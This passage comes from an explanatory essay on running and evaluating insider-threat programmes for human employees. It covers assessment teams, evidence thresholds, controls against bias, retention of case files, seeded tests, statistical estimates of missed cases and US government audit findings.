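A joint team of security, HR and a lawyer can consider an employee's grievance, her downloads and the legal limits together. Her manager should supply context but not vote, because he may want to keep her or get rid of her. The best evidence for such teams comes from schools. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) randomly assigned 40 schools in Virginia either to use a trained team with written guidelines for judging students' threats or to wait before starting one. Students who made threats in the schools with teams were more likely to get counselling and less likely to face a long suspension or a transfer. The trial could not show whether the teams prevented violence, and a student's threat is much easier to notice than a theft of files.

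The team needs written thresholds so that popular and unpopular engineers face the same rules. This table is a suggested starting point.

| Step | What the file must contain | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Check work records | A specific act, with a date | Intake analyst |
| Open an inquiry | A record that confirms the act, and no harmless cause in other records | Joint team |
| Interview the employee | Evidence from two independent sources, and a list of innocent explanations still to check | Named decision-maker |
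| Suspend or dismiss | The employee's answer, checked against records | Senior manager outside the employee's chain of command |

Political opinions, ancestry, relatives abroad and lawful complaints should not count towards any of these thresholds. If the danger is immediate, the decision-maker can suspend access at once and review the decision within a few days. Some of the evidence for fixing criteria in advance comes from hiring. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found that volunteers choosing a police chief tended to give more weight to whichever qualities the male candidate had, but those who committed to criteria beforehand did not show this bias. Nobody seems to have repeated this with security cases.

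The firm should also count how many people from each group reach each step, though small numbers make bias hard to detect. If a group makes up 10% of staff and the team interviews 25 people a year, five or more of them would come from that group by chance about one year in ten. Twenty out of 100 over four years would be much less likely to happen by chance.

Concerns about senior staff need to bypass anyone who works for or depends on the person reported. Hanssen's subordinates in New York could see him mishandling secrets, but nobody told his superiors. A company could send such concerns to a board member and an outside lawyer, who would also handle complaints about the insider-threat team. The evidence for this is case histories and surveys in which people say they would rarely report a senior colleague.

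Every open case should have one named decision-maker and a date for the next decision. Two task forces each thought the other was watching Hasan's emails, and a name on the file would have exposed the mistake. The evidence again comes mostly from individual cases, though it fits the bystander research on people who assume somebody else will act. A named decision-maker may escalate weak cases to protect himself, so his superiors should judge him by the reasons he recorded at the time, even when the outcome is bad.

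Before any interview, a reviewer who hasn't worked on the case should argue that the employee is innocent. Barbara O'Brien (2009) gave volunteers a mock police file and found that those who named a suspect early went on to favour evidence against him. Asking them why they might be wrong reduced the bias. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a person assigned to play devil's advocate prompted less original thinking than someone who really disagreed. The reviewer should therefore be free to decide either way, and the team should look for someone who already doubts the employee's guilt.

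The reviewer can also make investigators write down, before a test, which result would count in the employee's favour. If the FBI had recorded in advance that an innocent man would report the stranger at his door, it would have found it harder to hold Kelley's report against him.

The most difficult part is deciding when to delete a closed case, because keeping files too long can leave innocent people under suspicion, while deleting them too soon can lose a useful lead. The Commerce unit left people under suspicion indefinitely. If the firm of 20,000 kept for five years every report it closed without an interview, it would hold nearly 1,900 files, almost all about innocent people. But if the Defense Intelligence Agency had deleted every trace of the 1996 report after two years, only the investigator's memory would have linked Montes to the FBI's search.

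A reasonable compromise is to delete a report promptly once records disprove it. The team could seal an unresolved report about a specific act for five years and open it only if it receives independent evidence about the same person. A sealed report should not affect promotion or access. No study seems to have tested a retention period, so five years is a judgement. Some laws will require a shorter period, and others will forbid deletion while a lawsuit is under way.

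If an employee is interviewed or suspended and then cleared, the employer should tell them so in writing and repay any lost wages. It should also send the notice to everyone who knew about the suspicion, because a manager who heard only the accusation may go on believing it.

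## Testing whether the programme works

An organisation could adopt every practice described so far and still not know whether it would catch an insider. The counts most teams already keep, such as closed alerts and completed courses, measure how busy the programme is, and they can all improve while detection gets worse.

### Four misleading measures

| Measure | How it can improve while detection gets worse |
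|---|---|
| Alerts closed | Analysts spend two minutes on each alert instead of thirty |
| Reports received | Colleagues send in more trivial concerns, while people who know something serious stay silent |
| Training completed | The employer replaces practice with ten minutes of slides that everyone finishes |
| No incidents found | Somebody switches off a rule, or tired analysts dismiss the real cases |

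William Lietzau, then director of the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said the Defense Department's expanded insider-threat programmes were working, according to ExecutiveGov. He also said that staff had completed 4.85 million more insider-threat courses in the past fiscal year, but course completions don't measure whether staff would now recognise or report an insider.

Buying new software can mislead in the same way. Lang warns that organisations under pressure to "do something" may upgrade their monitoring software and then feel sufficiently protected, though he accepts that they are better protected than before. New software usually produces more alerts for analysts to close, so the number of alerts closed would rise even if the team caught nobody new.

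A year without detected incidents can be evidence against a programme. The firm of 20,000 might have four harmful insiders without knowing the number. If it has a 50% chance of catching each one, it will find none in about 6% of years. If the chance is only 10%, it will find none in about 66% of years.

### Sampling closed alerts

A more direct check is to have someone re-examine a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose the firm's detector produces 50,000 alerts a year, software closes nearly all of them, and a reviewer re-examines 300 of the closed alerts and finds no missed cases.

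If a share p of the closed alerts were real, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of roughly 3 ÷ n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If a sample of 300 alerts contains no real cases, the limit is 1%, which still allows 500 missed cases among 50,000 closed alerts.

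The sample is weak evidence because real cases are rare. If each of the firm's four insiders set off one alert and the software wrongly closed all four, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 98% of the time. The reviewer would need to examine about 26,000 alerts, more than half the total, to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every missed case. If she would recognise only 70%, the limit rises to about 1.4%, or 700 cases.

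But the firm shouldn't treat 500 as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a cautious upper limit can backfire when people use it in later calculations or decisions. They recommend using whatever else is known. Almost any reasonable guess about the number of thieves in the firm would make 500 missed cases very unlikely, but the sample alone can't rule them out.

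Sampling works much better for common faults. If analysts close 5% of alerts without opening the logs, a sample of 300 alerts will contain about 15 of those closures. The team should keep sampling to check the quality of its work, but use another method to estimate how many insiders it misses.

### What a seeded test can measure

If the firm plants 30 realistic fake cases (seeded tests) and catches them all, the rule of three puts the miss rate at no more than about 10%. *Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) uses the same numbers in an example for quality inspectors.

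The 10% limit can't be compared directly with the 1% limit from sampling, because they are percentages of different things. The 10% is a share of harmful cases, so the firm can say that its sensitivity to such cases is probably at least 90%. The 1% is a share of closed alerts, and it could hold even if the firm missed every insider.

The result applies only to cases like those in the test. Catching 30 clumsy bulk downloads would not show whether the firm could catch an engineer who slowly steals from his own project. If the firm instead ran five tests of each of six kinds and caught them all, the upper limit on the miss rate for each kind would be about 45%. (This figure comes from the full formula because the rule of three is too rough for such small samples.) A single miss in 30 similar tests would raise the limit from 10% to about 15%.

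A team could pass every test by escalating everything, so it should also count unnecessary escalations. The tests themselves may raise the score, because people find common targets more easily. Adding 30 fake cases to the 2,500 alerts analysts see in a year would make cases worth finding more than eight times as common, so the score may overstate how well analysts do in months without tests.

### How to run one

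The safest test uses an invented suspect, so that no real employee's name appears in the case. The firm could create a contractor with an HR record, a job and several weeks of ordinary activity, then have a tester use the account to copy worthless files to an outside address that the firm controls. The files need believable names, and the contractor needs a plausible excuse for copying them, because analysts will soon learn to recognise a fake that is too tidy.

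A detector that compares people with their colleagues may flag an invented contractor unusually easily, because the account has few colleagues or past meetings. A team can test the software alone by mixing simulated attacks into a copy of its real activity logs, as Google did with Facade.

Perhaps three people should know about a live test: the tester, a lawyer and a senior manager outside the insider-threat team. One of them must always be available to stop it before anyone questions a real employee, shuts down a system or calls the police. They should write down the planned actions beforehand and compare them with the logs afterwards, since a real thief could use the test as cover. Analysts must treat every alert as real until somebody tells them otherwise.

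The firm should score each part of the programme separately.

| Part | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Staged or simulated copying | Share of cases that raise an alert |
| Analyst | Fake alerts placed directly in the queue | Share pursued |
| Colleague | Messages from a fake outsider | Share of recipients who report |
| Manager | A report about an invented contractor | Share forwarded within a day, in the reporter's own words |

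Suppose the software flags 24 of 30 fake thefts and analysts pursue 18 of those. The overall score is 60%, and a manager who saw only that number might send the analysts for more training. But the analysts didn't pursue six of the 12 missed thefts, and the software didn't flag the other six, so the analysts had no chance to catch them.

MITRE's fake recruiter is a good model for testing colleagues, and MITRE says other organisations can reuse its method to measure how often their own staff report. Lang divides reporting into identifying a concern, reporting it, assessing it and following it up. A firm could score these separately by asking recipients whether they recognised the approach and checking whether those who reported it got a reply. As in training, written cases are safer than staged misconduct by a coworker, but they show only what people say they would do.

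The debrief should happen within a few days. The organiser explains what was fake, then asks the people involved what they saw and why their decision made sense at the time. An analyst who closed the case may not have seen a record that the software should have displayed. Senior managers should receive scores for each part of the programme but not the names of people who missed something, because analysts will start looking for tests instead of insiders if managers punish mistakes.

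### Consent and trust

Employees can't fully consent to a surprise test, because knowing the details would spoil it. As with practice messages, an employer can announce in advance that it will run tests and promise not to use the results against anyone. It can also consult staff representatives and have someone outside security approve each plan. But announcing the tests isn't the same as getting consent, because few people can refuse without changing jobs. The tests should therefore be ones that hardly anyone would mind afterwards. Researchers who want to interview staff about a test should ask for separate consent.

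In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent employees a phishing test disguised as an email offering a $650 holiday bonus. The company apologised after public criticism. The test was realistic, since criminals might well send such an email, but employees had good reason to resent it. An employer should not use false news about pay, redundancies, health or family in its tests.

Tests that involve reporting a colleague could do more lasting damage. An employee who worried for a week before reporting a contractor, then learned that he didn't exist, may feel foolish and assume that the next odd event is also a test. The employer should quickly tell her it was a test and thank her as it would for a real report. It makes sense to run these tests rarely, perhaps once a year. Analysts can be tested more often because they can agree to regular tests when they take the job. These frequencies are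 a judgement about what staff will tolerate.

### Estimating missed cases from two sources

An organisation with enough confirmed cases can estimate how many harmful insiders it missed by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose that over several years a large agency finds 12 through alerts and 10 through colleagues' reports, including four found both ways, for a total of 18.

Colleagues found ten people, and the software independently found four of those ten, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all insiders. If its 12 cases are 40% of the total, the total is 30:

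12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

That leaves 12 insiders whom nobody has found. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake.

The estimate is too low when the same people evade both sources. Suppose the agency also has 20 careful insiders who set off no alerts and behave normally around colleagues. The counts would still be 12, 10 and 4, and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 50, with 32 unseen. This error is likely because an insider who takes care to hide from software will probably hide from colleagues too.

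The estimate will also be too low if investigators create overlap between the sources, for example by asking colleagues about someone the software has already flagged. It can be too high if the sources detect different kinds of harm. Alerts may find thieves while colleagues report violence, so few people appear in both groups. The agency should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of harm and count only colleagues' unprompted reports.

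Small numbers also make the estimate uncertain. An overlap of three instead of four would raise the estimate to 40, and an overlap of six would lower it to 20. The firm of 20,000, with about four insiders, has too few cases to use the method.

### What US government audits measure

Government auditors have mostly checked whether agencies follow the rules. *Insider Threats* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), assessed the Defense Department's progress in setting up an insider-threat programme. In *Nuclear Security* (2023), GAO reported that the Department of Energy, which looks after US nuclear weapons, still lacked seven required measures more than eight years after starting its programme. Independent reviewers had already given the department nearly 50 findings and recommendations.

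By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations to the department and considered the other two partly addressed. It closed four of the five largely because the department issued a revised order in December 2024. The order defines the duties of contractors and local teams more clearly, but it doesn't show that they are carrying out those duties or catching more insiders.

Insider-threat hubs in the Defense Department's branches and agencies must forward serious incidents to a central analysis centre. For *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022), the department's inspector general examined 200 actual incidents that five hubs should have forwarded and found that 85 had not reached the centre by March 2021. Of the 102 forwarded incidents with usable dates, half took more than six months to reach it, and eight took more than two years.

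One unreported case at the Defense Logistics Agency involved an employee whose personality had changed sharply. The employee was hostile to staff and had written to senior managers idealising Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency files in 2013. Army officials said another incident was not a priority because it was not high risk, although their own tracker labelled it high risk. The auditors blamed a lack of deadlines and a lack of checks on whether hubs complied.

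The auditors did not draw a random sample but deliberately included 72 incidents that the hubs had marked as not forwarded, so the 85 out of 200 is not an estimate of how often hubs fail. But at least 13 of the 85 must have come from incidents that the hubs' own records listed as forwarded. Much like PERSEREC's comparison of official records, the audit also covered only incidents that the hubs already knew about, so it would have found no failures at a hub that had never detected anyone.

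More recent audits have the same limit. In a review of publicly accessible information about the military, GAO found that eight of ten Defense Department components had not assessed threats in all the required areas, which include insider threat. At the Transportation Security Administration, auditors sampled 362 of the 6,179 employees who left in fiscal 2024 and found that the agency did not consistently disable accounts within three days, according to ExecutiveGov's *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit* (2026). Checking this safeguard is useful because a former employee with a working account can still do harm, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the harm.

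*Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 29 September 2026) reports an inspector general's findings about follow-up at US Citizenship and Immigration Services. The Department of Homeland Security disputes the findings and says it is "simply incorrect" to suggest that the employees held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting. Whichever side is right, officials already had concerns about these employees.

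Compliance audits are still worthwhile, because an agency that keeps no logs or never forwards incidents will miss people it could have caught. But they don't measure what share of insider threats an agency detects. In 2015, the Department of Homeland Security tested detection at airport checkpoints by sending undercover teams through with mock explosives or banned weapons, and the teams reportedly succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. An inspector general could test an insider-threat hub in a similar way, using invented contractors and worthless files.
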